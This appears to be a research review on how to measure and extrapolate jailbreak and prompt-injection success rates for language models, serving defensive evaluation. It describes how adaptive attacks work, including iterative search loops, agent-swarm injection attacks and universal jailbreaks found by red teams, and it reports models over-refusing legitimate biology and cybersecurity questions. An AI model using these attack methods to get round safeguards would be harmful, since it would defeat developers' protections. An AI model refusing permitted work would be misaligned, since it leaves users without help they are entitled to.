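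If the tester knows the judge's error rates, she can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

a = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In this example, (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) gives 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to estimate the judge's error rates from human-labelled responses, and how to calculate a confidence interval that allows for errors in those estimates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

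Even a good judge makes low success rates hard to estimate. If people label 200 responses as failures and the judge counted four of them as successes, the FPR could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%. At 5%, the formula gives a negative true success rate. When successes are rare, it is better for people to read every response the judge flagged. In the example, reading all 288 flagged responses would remove the false successes but would not recover the ten real ones the judge missed.

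More attempts at each goal produce more false positives as well as more real successes. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with an FPR of 1% would mark about 39.5% of goals as reached after 50 failed attempts at each, assuming its mistakes are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a similar effect in real data, using 6,642 human labels for responses to several attacks. One of these, best-of-N, makes random changes to a request and samples many responses. In one comparison, it had the highest ASR before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

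The title comes from another finding, that four well-known judges did only slightly better than chance. But people labelled only responses that a different judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The four judges would probably be more accurate across all responses.

An attack's ASR can depend heavily on the choice of judge. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its ASR was 96.0% with a judge that counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% with a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answer was. When they read 50 responses from one of the models, 31 had only translated the request back into English.

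Judges can also miss real successes. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, gave the same 900 responses to eight judges and got ASRs from 1.0% to 24.8%. On a second set of 900, a judge built on the small model Llama 3.1 8B found no successes, while the larger judges found 7% to 20%. The small judge still agreed with the study's reference judge on 78% of the responses, because most were clear refusals. It tended to label harmful answers as "evasive", especially when the attack had asked for them as fiction or history. Anyone relying on it could have declared an unsafe model safe. Bin Safi suggests publishing how often a judge uses each label, since seeing 180 "evasive" responses and no successes would prompt someone to read some of those responses.

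Using the same judge for every model removes one source of error but leaves others. The five-judge panel in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* may have been better at recognising harmful answers from one of the three target models than from another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found requests on which its judges almost all agreed but were usually wrong. Testers therefore need to check the judge against human labels separately for each model and attack.

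### Are the requests really harmful?

An ASR can also mislead when the test contains the wrong requests. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were meant to break the usage policies of large AI companies. Without any jailbreak, the models they tested answered between 31% and 52% of them, and more than 80% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the requests themselves were a simpler explanation for these rates than very unsafe models. Some were acceptable to answer, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps and another asking how subscriptions to adult websites work.

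They then compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's policy at the time. Answering would clearly have broken the policy for one request, was borderline for seven, and was clearly allowed for two. Many of the requests asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign materials for different groups, without asking it to do so. Chu and colleagues had reported an ASR above 0.80 in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as evidence that the models broke the policy, but too few of the requests were clear violations for the figure to support that conclusion.

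Even two lists of genuinely harmful requests may give different results. Bin Safi combined requests from two well-known collections with the same nine kinds of attack. According to the reference judge, the model responded without refusing 58% of the time for one collection and 43% for the other. Differences in subject matter explained part of the gap. A developer who switches collections between two versions of a model could easily mistake such a gap for a change in the model.

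Before a test, someone who knows the policy should therefore read each request and check whether a full answer would break it. This takes an afternoon for 160 requests. For a collection of several thousand, reading a random sample would at least show roughly how common the problem is.

### The cost of refusing

A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so an ASR alone can't show whether a new filter is an improvement. The tester therefore also sends the model legitimate requests that resemble forbidden ones, such as a nurse's question about a dangerous dose, and reports the share it refuses. If a new version has a lower ASR but refuses more legitimate requests, the developer has to decide whether the extra protection justifies the additional refusals.

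This drawback was considerable for Claude Fable 5. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the model fell back to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported that the model refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures are compatible with Anthropic's launch figure of under 5% of sessions, because they count tasks or questions instead and cover different mixes of questions.

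Refusals also need a definition, because a user whose question goes to a weaker model still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. Vals AI handled this by publishing two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the weaker model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

### What a usable report contains

Many testers attack a model to find weaknesses, and they don't need an attack success rate (ASR) for that. A single planted email that makes an assistant forward someone's inbox is enough to justify a fix. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise the use of ASRs to compare systems or attacks, but accept that red teaming can be valuable simply because it produces examples of bad behaviour. Such an example still depends on a sound judgement that the behaviour was harmful, though it doesn't depend on a representative list of goals or an equal number of attempts. If a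 team finds 12 weaknesses in one model and five in the next, those counts alone don't show that the second is safer.

When a report does give an ASR, readers need enough detail to work out which probability it estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues, and Bin Safi each recommend details to disclose. The table combines their main recommendations and adds a refusal rate, using invented figures for a chatbot.

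| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Goals | 400 requests for help with fraud, drawn at random from a list of 3,000 that a policy expert had checked |
| Success criterion | The response gives instructions that would help commit the fraud; merely failing to refuse doesn't count |
| Target | The exact model version, system prompt, temperature and filters |
| Attack | Queries only; the name of the attacking model; all settings tried, with the result for each |
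| Attempts and counting | Ten attempts per goal, with a goal counted if any attempt works: 24 of 400 goals (6%), from 44 of 4,000 responses (1.1%) |
| Baseline | The unchanged requests, also with ten attempts each: 3 of 400 goals |
| Judge | The judge's version and instructions; it flagged 71 responses, and people confirmed 44 |
| Missed successes | People read 300 of the unflagged responses, chosen at random, and found none |
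| Legitimate requests refused | 35 of 500 on similar subjects (7%) |
| Uncertainty | A 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 9% for the share of goals reached |

The tester should also keep every response and the judge's verdict on it. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published papers often define their ASR ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their code, and that these problems usually can't be corrected later without detailed records. With those records, another researcher could recalculate the ASR for one attempt or five, or run a better judge on the same responses.

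Even the report in the table leaves some doubt. People found no missed successes in a sample of 300 responses that the judge didn't flag, but that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1% among all 3,929 unflagged responses. That would be 39 more harmful responses, nearly as many as the 44 that people confirmed. The confidence interval doesn't include this uncertainty because it accounts only for the random choice of the 400 goals. People would have to read more of the unflagged responses to reduce the uncertainty.

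## How far can a small test be extrapolated to millions of attempts?

If 300 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%. Suppose each independent attempt succeeds with probability p. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, and the one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because −ln 0.05 is about 3. (A two-sided interval gives a slightly higher limit, about 3.7/n.)

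A success rate of 1% would mean 10,000 successes in a million attempts. To lower the bound to one in a million, a tester would need three million attempts with no successes. At six seconds each, those attempts would take about seven months to run one after another.

The bound also holds only for attempts drawn in the same way as those in the test, and an attacker doesn't draw at random. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets past the model. A test of 300 random wordings would include no successful ones 97% of the time. An attacker who finds one can reuse and publish it, so the success rate over the next million attempts may be much closer to 100% than to 0.01%.

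### Why the average rate is not enough

Even when attempts are random, the average success rate doesn't determine what happens when an attacker keeps trying, because some goals are easier to reach than others. Let θ be the chance that one attempt at a given goal succeeds. N independent attempts at that goal all fail with probability (1 − θ)^N, so the share of goals reached within N attempts is

ASR@N = 1 − E[(1 − θ)^N]

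where E is the average over goals.

When N is large, the result depends almost entirely on the hardest goals. At least one of 100 attempts will almost certainly succeed whether θ is 25% or 75%, but the difference between a θ of one in a thousand and one in a million matters a great deal.

This is why it is risky to plot ASR for the first few attempts and extend the line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tested such extrapolations on jailbreaks, mathematics and programming problems, using records of 10,000 attempts per problem. Straight lines on logarithmic axes often predicted success rates above 100%. The early part of the curve mostly reflects the easier goals, but the rest depends on the hard ones. Kazdan and colleagues got better predictions by estimating how θ varies between problems and calculating the curve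 from that estimate.

### The SABER model

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, apply the same idea to jailbreaks. Their method, SABER, assumes that θ follows a Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1)

The average θ is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, the density piles up near zero, so many goals have a tiny chance of yielding. Averaging (1 − θ)^N over this distribution gives

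ASR@N = 1 − [Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + N)] / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. For large N, this simplifies to the scaling law

ASR@N ≈ 1 − C × N^(−α), with C = Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)

The share of goals not yet reached therefore shrinks as a power of N, and a larger α makes it shrink faster. (One passage in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.)

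Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. With these values, the exact formula gives an ASR of 9% at one attempt, 74% at 100 and 89% at 1,000. Each further tenfold increase in attempts cuts the gap between the ASR and 100% by about 60%, since 10^(−0.4) is about 0.4. At a million attempts, the ASR would be 99.3%.

Differences in α also explain how one attack can overtake another. Against GPT-4.1-mini, adding a machine-written suffix to the request had a higher single-attempt ASR than randomly changing its letters and capitals, but by 15 attempts the random changes had the higher ASR. The fitted α was 0.16 for the suffix attack and 0.37 for the random changes. At 1,000 attempts, the suffix attack reached 75% of goals and the random changes reached 93%.

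To fit the model, a tester makes n attempts at each goal, counts the successes, and finds the α and β that make those counts most probable. A goal with no successes in 100 attempts may still be reachable. If its θ is 0.2%, there is an 82% chance that 100 attempts all fail, but an 86% chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds. Using each goal's observed success rate as its true θ would be simpler, but it would count such a goal as unreachable.

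SABER's main version starts from the measured ASR@n and uses only α to extend it:

predicted ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

In the example, 26% of goals remain unreached after 100 attempts. Multiplying by 0.1^0.4 leaves about 10.5% at 1,000, close to the exact result.

Spreading a fixed number of attempts over many goals is usually better than concentrating them on a few. In the simulation, 10,000 attempts gave the most precise estimate of α when they were divided into about ten attempts at each of 1,000 goals.

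### How well SABER predicted

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench goals, using three attacks, two target models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts per goal to establish the true curves, then gave SABER only 100 of them. It predicted ASR@1000 with a mean error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. The abstract and main table report these figures, but the introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25, and the discussion of the results gives 1.8 against 9.4. SABER is much more accurate in every version.

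The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. From 200 attempts per goal, it predicted that one attack would need 466 attempts to reach 95% of goals, and the true number was 484. For another attack, it predicted 381, and the true number was 320.

This is good evidence for a tenfold extrapolation, with some reservations. In six of the 12 combinations, the true ASR@1000 was above 97%, which left little room to overestimate it. SABER's prediction was too low in nine of the 12, which is dangerous for a developer because it understates the risk. In the worst case, it predicted 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%. SABER also predicts what the judge will count as a success, including the judge's mistakes. For the random-changes attack on Llama 3.1 8B, ASR@1000 was 98% with one judge and 88% with the other.

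### Goals that never yield

*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) modified the Beta assumption to estimate what more attempts would achieve. Zhang, Liu and colleagues had made 100 attempts at each of 100 goals on three small open models with an added defence. Their attack reached 67%, 22% and 15% of the goals, so on two of the models it never reached most of them. Because a Beta distribution gives every goal some chance of being reached, they added a share of goals with no chance at all and fitted a Beta distribution to the rest.

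The fitted curves were wrong even at 100 attempts, where they gave 55.3%, 18.9% and 9.3%. Zhang and colleagues attributed the error to the bimodal distribution of success rates. For some goals, nearly every attempt succeeded, while for a long tail of others, attempts rarely did. They drew no conclusions about what happens beyond 100 attempts.

Their result counts against the Beta assumption more than against SABER's predictions, because they fitted the distribution by a cruder method, the method of moments, and did not use the formula that starts from the measured ASR. That formula would have matched their figures at 100 attempts automatically, but its forecast could still have risen at the wrong rate from there. In Feng and colleagues' own checks, the Beta distribution fitted acceptably in nine of the 12 combinations, and the poor fits showed signs of the same two-peaked pattern. SABER's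 average error was 1.2 points in those nine and 2.9 points in the other three.

Unreachable goals change the far end of the curve. If a share π of goals never yields, perhaps because a filter always blocks them, the scaling law becomes

ASR@N ≈ (1 − π) × (1 − C × N^(−α))

and ASR can never exceed 1 − π. The table applies this to the earlier example, with α = 0.4 and β = 4 for the reachable goals. In the last column, the hardest 20% of goals do yield, but only once in 100,000 attempts on average.

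| Attempts per goal | All goals follow the Beta distribution | 20% never yield | 20% yield once in 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.3% | 79.5% | 99.5% |

The last two columns are almost identical up to 1,000 attempts, and no practical test could tell them apart. At a million attempts, attacks still fail on a fifth of the goals for one model and on almost none for the other. A developer who wants to claim a ceiling on attack success therefore needs a reason beyond the test results, such as application code that makes the harmful action impossible.

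### Forecasting the riskiest request

SABER describes an attacker who keeps trying to reach the same goals. A company with many users also has to consider billions of different requests, any of which might get a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts how risky the worst of those requests will be.

For each request in a test set, they measure the probability p that the model gives a specified harmful response. This is informative even when every sampled answer is a refusal, because p may be one in a million for one request and one in a trillion for another. Let Q(n) be the level of p that one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that Q(n) roughly follows a power law:

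−log Q(n) ≈ A × n^(−k)

The method fits A and k to the ten riskiest requests in the test set and extends the curve. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has a probability p of 10^(−8) of getting the harmful response, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 10^(−6). The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in requests, it reaches 4.5, then 3.4, then 2.5. The riskiest of a million requests would then get the harmful response about once in 340 tries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, supports this extrapolation because it shows that the highest values of many distributions follow a simple pattern, whatever the rest looks like.

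To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write many requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then measured the responses of Anthropic models from 2024. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the predicted probability was within one order of magnitude of the true one for 86% of misuse forecasts. Across all the sizes they tried, including test sets of only 100 requests, 72% were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low.

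One order of magnitude is a generous margin. A forecast of 1 in 1,000 would pass if the true rate were anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. That is precise enough to warn a developer that a failure will probably appear after release, but too coarse for a release gate with a strict numerical limit. For most of the tests, p was the probability of one exact sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out harmful answers worded differently.

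Small risks add up, so the worst request isn't the only concern. If each of a million requests has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, no single request looks dangerous, but the developer should expect about ten such responses.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme value theory, after estimating each request's risk with a more efficient sampling method. Its test used 30% of a set of 7,725 requests to predict the risk in the other 70%, a much shorter extrapolation.

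Forecasts of this kind can fail badly when real users send a rare type of request that the test set lacks. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the example of a model that wrongly complies with one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, while ten billion prompts from real users would contain about a hundred. If those prompts differ in kind from the rest, a forecast based on the riskiest prompts in the test won't account for them.

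Schwarzer and Niekum then applied Jones and colleagues' method to real prompts labeled toxic in a public collection of chats, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They propose training the model until its worst failures follow the forecast line. In two artificial settings, a password-guarding game and a simple grid world, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60.

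### Making rare failures common enough to count

Some researchers estimate rare failures with more efficient sampling methods instead of extrapolating. With plain sampling, a tester would need 100 million answers to see about ten failures of a kind that occurs once in ten million answers. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes probabilities between 10^(−5) and 10^(−9) as too small to estimate by plain sampling.

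In importance sampling, the tester draws answers from a model altered to fail more often, then weights each answer to correct for the alteration. If the altered model gives a certain harmful answer once in 100 tries and the original gives it once in ten million, each occurrence counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. But the altered model may seldom produce some of the failures to which the original is prone, as *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains. The tester may then miss those failures entirely, or see one by luck and give it an enormous weight.

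Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model, not an altered one. They periodically shift effort towards partly written answers that the model's internal activity suggests are more likely to end in the failure.

An ordinary attack suite can't replace these methods, because it searches for failures regardless of how unusual they are. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that such a search shows where and how a model fails, but not how likely the failure is among ordinary prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum also warn that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, even during a test.

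### What has to stay the same

All these estimates assume that the model and the distribution of requests stay the same as in the test. Feng and colleagues stress that α and β describe one combination of attack, model, judge and goals, so a tester should refit them whenever the system prompt or a filter changes. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test requests from past use or a small trial release, but acknowledge that people may use a new model in new ways.

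The distance of the extrapolation also matters. Feng and colleagues checked their predictions up to 1,000 attempts per goal, so a forecast for a million attempts would go three orders of magnitude beyond what they checked. Jones and colleagues extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude. Kazdan and colleagues, who also stopped at 1,000 attempts, note that frontier companies need forecasts several orders of magnitude further out, though these companies can also afford far more samples.

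Finally, the formula for ASR@N assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Kazdan and colleagues exclude jailbreaks that use the results of earlier attempts. An attacker who learns from her failures raises θ, so a curve fitted to random attempts may greatly underestimate her success rate over the same number of attempts.

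## Why do models that pass fixed suites fail against adaptive attackers?

The attacks in a static suite existed before anyone saw the model under test. An adaptive attacker studies that model and its defences, and changes her attack until it works. A model can pass the suite and still fail against her if four things are true:

- The developer chooses a defence first and changes it only occasionally.
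- The attacker can find out how the defence behaves, either by sending inputs and reading the replies or from a published description.
- She can use what she learns to improve her next attempt, and she can afford many attempts.
- At least one possible input gets past the defence.

If a model that passes a fixed suite still fails on some inputs, an adaptive attacker will probably find one eventually, and we can't tell from the suite's score how long that will take.

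Let s(a, d) be the chance that attack a succeeds against defence d. A suite with a fixed set of attacks F measures the average of s(a, d) over F. The adaptive attacker looks for

max over a in A of s(a, d)

where A contains every attack that the threat model allows. The suite's score is only a lower bound on this maximum, which can be far higher. Developers also tend to choose d with F, or similar attacks, in mind. That lowers the average without necessarily lowering the maximum.

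Researchers had already learned this from image classifiers, where attacks adapted to each defence broke most of the defences that had passed standard tests. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adds that training a classifier on a fixed collection of adversarial examples did not protect it from new ones. Only adversarial training that ran a fresh attack at every step gave meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of change used in training. The paper argues that researchers neglected this lesson when they turned to language models, and tested defences on old lists of jailbreaks or with generic attacks with small budgets.

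### Twelve defences, attacked again

Nasr and colleagues, most of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences for language models and presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Three of the defences add instructions or markers to the prompt, three train the model on attacks, four use a separate filter, and two rely on a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

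All the attacks repeated the same loop of proposing inputs, scoring the results, and using the most promising inputs to write the next ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways. One used gradients, one trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, one had a language model rewrite the best attempts so far, and one was an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

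The originally reported ASRs were near zero for most of the defences, and the new attacks raised most of them above 90%. Two prompt-based defences had an ASR of about 1% against the static attacks in AgentDojo and over 95% against the adaptive search. For a model trained to resist prompt injection, the ASR rose from 2% to 96%. The search had an ASR of 71% against the most resistant filter. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand to confirm that they had not just exploited flaws in the scoring.

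Knowing how a defence worked helped the attacker, but attacks often succeeded without that knowledge. Against one of the hidden checks, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence and 95% of the time with full knowledge of its design.

The attackers had some advantages over real attackers. Against the filters, the search program received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a real product would probably hide. The human contestants got less feedback, but they still found 123 successful injections under the strictest filter setting. The adaptive attacks could also make many attempts at each goal, so a rise from 1% to 95% reflects both the additional attempts and what the attacks learned from each one.

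### Repetition or learning?

The benchmark in *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, ICML 2026) helps separate these two effects. It has 21 scenarios in which a target model does a job while an attacker controls part of what the target reads. In one, the attacker's goal is to make the target give a particular vendor a high audit score. The attacker, also a language model, gets up to 15 rounds and sees all the target's earlier replies, while the target starts each round with no memory of the previous ones.

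Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests. Counting only the first round, the ASR was 0% against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini. Over 15 rounds it was 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and still rising at the last round. (The conference abstract gives slightly different figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.)

Repetition alone could explain much of the rise for Gemini, since 15 independent attempts with a 1% chance each would produce at least one success about 14% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three scenarios. Attackers given 15 attempts won 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier attempts and the replies, and none of 36 when they could not. The samples are small, but a difference this large would very rarely arise by chance.

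They also saved the inputs from 62 successful contests and replayed them. The saved attacks worked again in 67% of trials on the model they had beaten, but in only 12% of trials on the other two models. Many static suites consist of attacks that once beat some other model, so we should expect few of these attacks to work even on a model with serious weaknesses of its own. Transfer also depended on direction. Attacks developed against GPT-5.4 beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks developed against Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

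Attacks also succeeded less often when the target remembered earlier rounds. In a separate test with the same attacker instructions, the ASR was 31% with that memory and 57% when the target started afresh each round. An attacker who can open new sessions at will removes that advantage. These experiments used older models, and the targets had no real tools.

### Newer models and stronger attackers

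Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that static prompt injections had almost stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025. To find out whether the problem was solved, they built an attacker at Google DeepMind made up of 16 agents in eight teams. Each agent writes injections, sees how the target responds, and shares notes and its best attempts with the others. Together, the agents get at most 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios.

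The attacker always tries to trigger a tool call unrelated to the user's task, such as recording someone's blood pressure while the user books a tutoring session. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded.

| Target | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacking, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 97% | 99% |
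| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 92% | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94% | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon is much more robust than the other models, but a developer who tested it only with the weaker attacker would have reported a perfect score. An adaptive test with a weak attacker can therefore overstate robustness, just as a static test can.

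These rates probably overstate the danger to Gemini users. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Gemini models have in real products. They also chose mostly harmless goals, to test whether a model sticks to the user's task rather than whether it recognises danger. In a smaller test, they left the protections on and attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash, the weakest Gemini model in the table, in 80 AgentDojo scenarios. A version of their attacker succeeded in six scenarios within 25 attempts, and an existing open-source attack succeeded in two.

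Jailbreaks show a similar pattern. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* reports that fixed disguises succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8, while the adaptive tree search TAP succeeded in 8.5%. These rates overstate the gap because each of six disguises counts as a separate attempt, while a whole tree search counts as one. Per request, the disguises succeeded at most about 1% of the time.

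Against the newer Fable 5.1, however, rewriting a request once in a persuasive style, with no feedback, worked 7.6% of the time, almost as often as the tree search (8.8%). The same attack worked on Fable 5 only 0.4% of the time. The tests of Fable 5.1 used a newer attacking model, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a new version can evidently be weak against attacks that don't adapt, so developers have a reason to keep running fixed suites.

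GPT-5.6 performed very differently in two kinds of test. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 mostly public techniques into 1,500 jailbreaks and tried them on four frontier models in July. They looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that work on more than 75% of harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. They found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, but they left out every method that adapts to the target's replies.

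The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did use adaptive methods. It found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards in every round of testing up to launch, some within hours, according to a summary of OpenAI's system card by the security company Penligent. The testers had extensive grey-box access, and OpenAI may have fixed some of the weaknesses before launch. The two results are therefore compatible, but someone who had seen only the first would have overestimated the safeguards.

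### People against programs

In 2024, people were clearly better than automated attacks at jailbreaking language models. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues gave experienced testers up to 30 minutes for each of 240 HarmBench goals, and sometimes a second or third person tried again. Against three open defences, the testers reached between 52% and 88% of the goals. Six automated attacks combined reached between 8% and 68%, and did worse than the testers against every defence. The comparison is not quite even, because the testers could hold a conversation with the model, while most of the automated attacks had to succeed in a single message.

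A year later, Nasr and colleagues also found that human attackers collectively outperformed an automated attack. On a selected set of scenarios, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants as a group succeeded every time. The group got credit for a scenario if any contestant beat it, so a typical contestant may well have done worse than the program.

To learn whether people can still beat the newest models, testers have to let them attack those models directly. Attacks from a large public competition succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, and Kurakin and colleagues suggest that human testing may therefore now be close to its limit. But those are stored attacks transferred to newer models, so this is a static test, and Jain and colleagues' replays suggest that most stored attacks would fail on a new target anyway.

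The best testers use both approaches. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that when a model refused a dangerous request, members of AISI's red team used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it complied.

### How much effort does a real attacker need?

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked at all. They accept defences that rely on computational difficulty, as encryption does, but not ones that a cluster of GPUs can break in a day. One could object that real attackers have limited budgets.

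The reply is correct, but many of these attacks needed only a modest budget. Jain and colleagues' attackers had 15 attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, where an adaptive attacker in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. An attacker who wants to plant an email in a stranger's inbox can practise on her own account first. If Jain and colleagues' replays are a guide, an attack that worked there would work again on the same model about two times in three.

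#### Hours of expert time

Making attacks harder is itself a kind of security, as it is for locks and safes. The UK AI Security Institute measures this by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. The experts needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the first model, using a publicly known weakness. The second took them more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would need far longer.

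The improvement was uneven. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies, who leads the red team, reported that jailbreaks took about five hours to develop for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The Decoder reported that in 2026 the team needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test of GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. These tests covered different subjects and probably involved different access, so they don't establish a trend beyond the first large improvement. By the time of its trends report, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

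The average time experts take to break a defence can also be a misleading measure of its strength. In Li and colleagues' study, the average successful jailbreak took between 13 and 17 minutes on each of the four defences, although testers succeeded far more often on one than on another. Testers had to stop after 30 minutes and the average left out everyone who failed, so a stronger defence could stop many more people without raising the average. The share of testers who succeed within 10 minutes, an hour or a day is a better measure.

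#### Dollars per jailbreak

Timm and colleagues estimate that someone combining their techniques at random would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one this way would cost at least $14,000.

These figures depend on how the attacker searches. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When experts chose the combinations, 385 of 500 worked on Grok and 231 of 500 on Gemini. The $14,000 is a lower bound only for random search. Since AISI's experts found some jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 within hours, a skilled attacker with similar access might spend much less.

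Whether the cost of a jailbreak deters an attacker depends on what the attacker stands to gain. A fraudster who makes $200 from each victim recovers the cost of a $14,000 jailbreak after 70 victims, provided it keeps working that long, so detecting and fixing jailbreaks quickly adds protection. Neither $14,000 nor a day of expert work is much of an obstacle to a well-funded group that wants to build a weapon. AISI still sees value in delay, because strong safeguards on the most capable models give governments and defenders time to prepare before the same capability becomes cheap and widely available.

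#### Unskilled attackers

Many attackers copy a jailbreak from a forum instead of adapting their attacks. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are useful against these attackers, as one layer of protection among several. A static suite is a reasonable test of that layer, and a failure shows that known attacks still work. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), some of the jailbreaks that worked in Timm and colleagues' tests used components that anyone could find in about 15 minutes with a search engine. Timm and colleagues therefore treat passing their standard as a minimum requirement, not as proof of security.

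But the gap between skilled and unskilled attackers may not last long. Someone with no expertise can copy a new jailbreak as soon as an expert publishes it, and may also be able to have an AI model adapt attacks for them, as Kurakin and colleagues did.

### Defences that limit what an attack can do

Most of the defences above depend on a model recognising or resisting an attack. Another approach accepts that the model may be fooled and uses ordinary code to decide which actions an agent may take. Fooling the model is then no longer enough, so there may be no input that makes the attack succeed. Narisetty and colleagues compare several such systems. One of them, CaMeL, completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack with no successful injections of the kind it was designed to stop, compared with 84% for an undefended agent.

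Most of the evidence for these systems also comes from static suites, so Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test of Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. With a small open model as the agent, Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. A handwritten attack designed to get around Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time.

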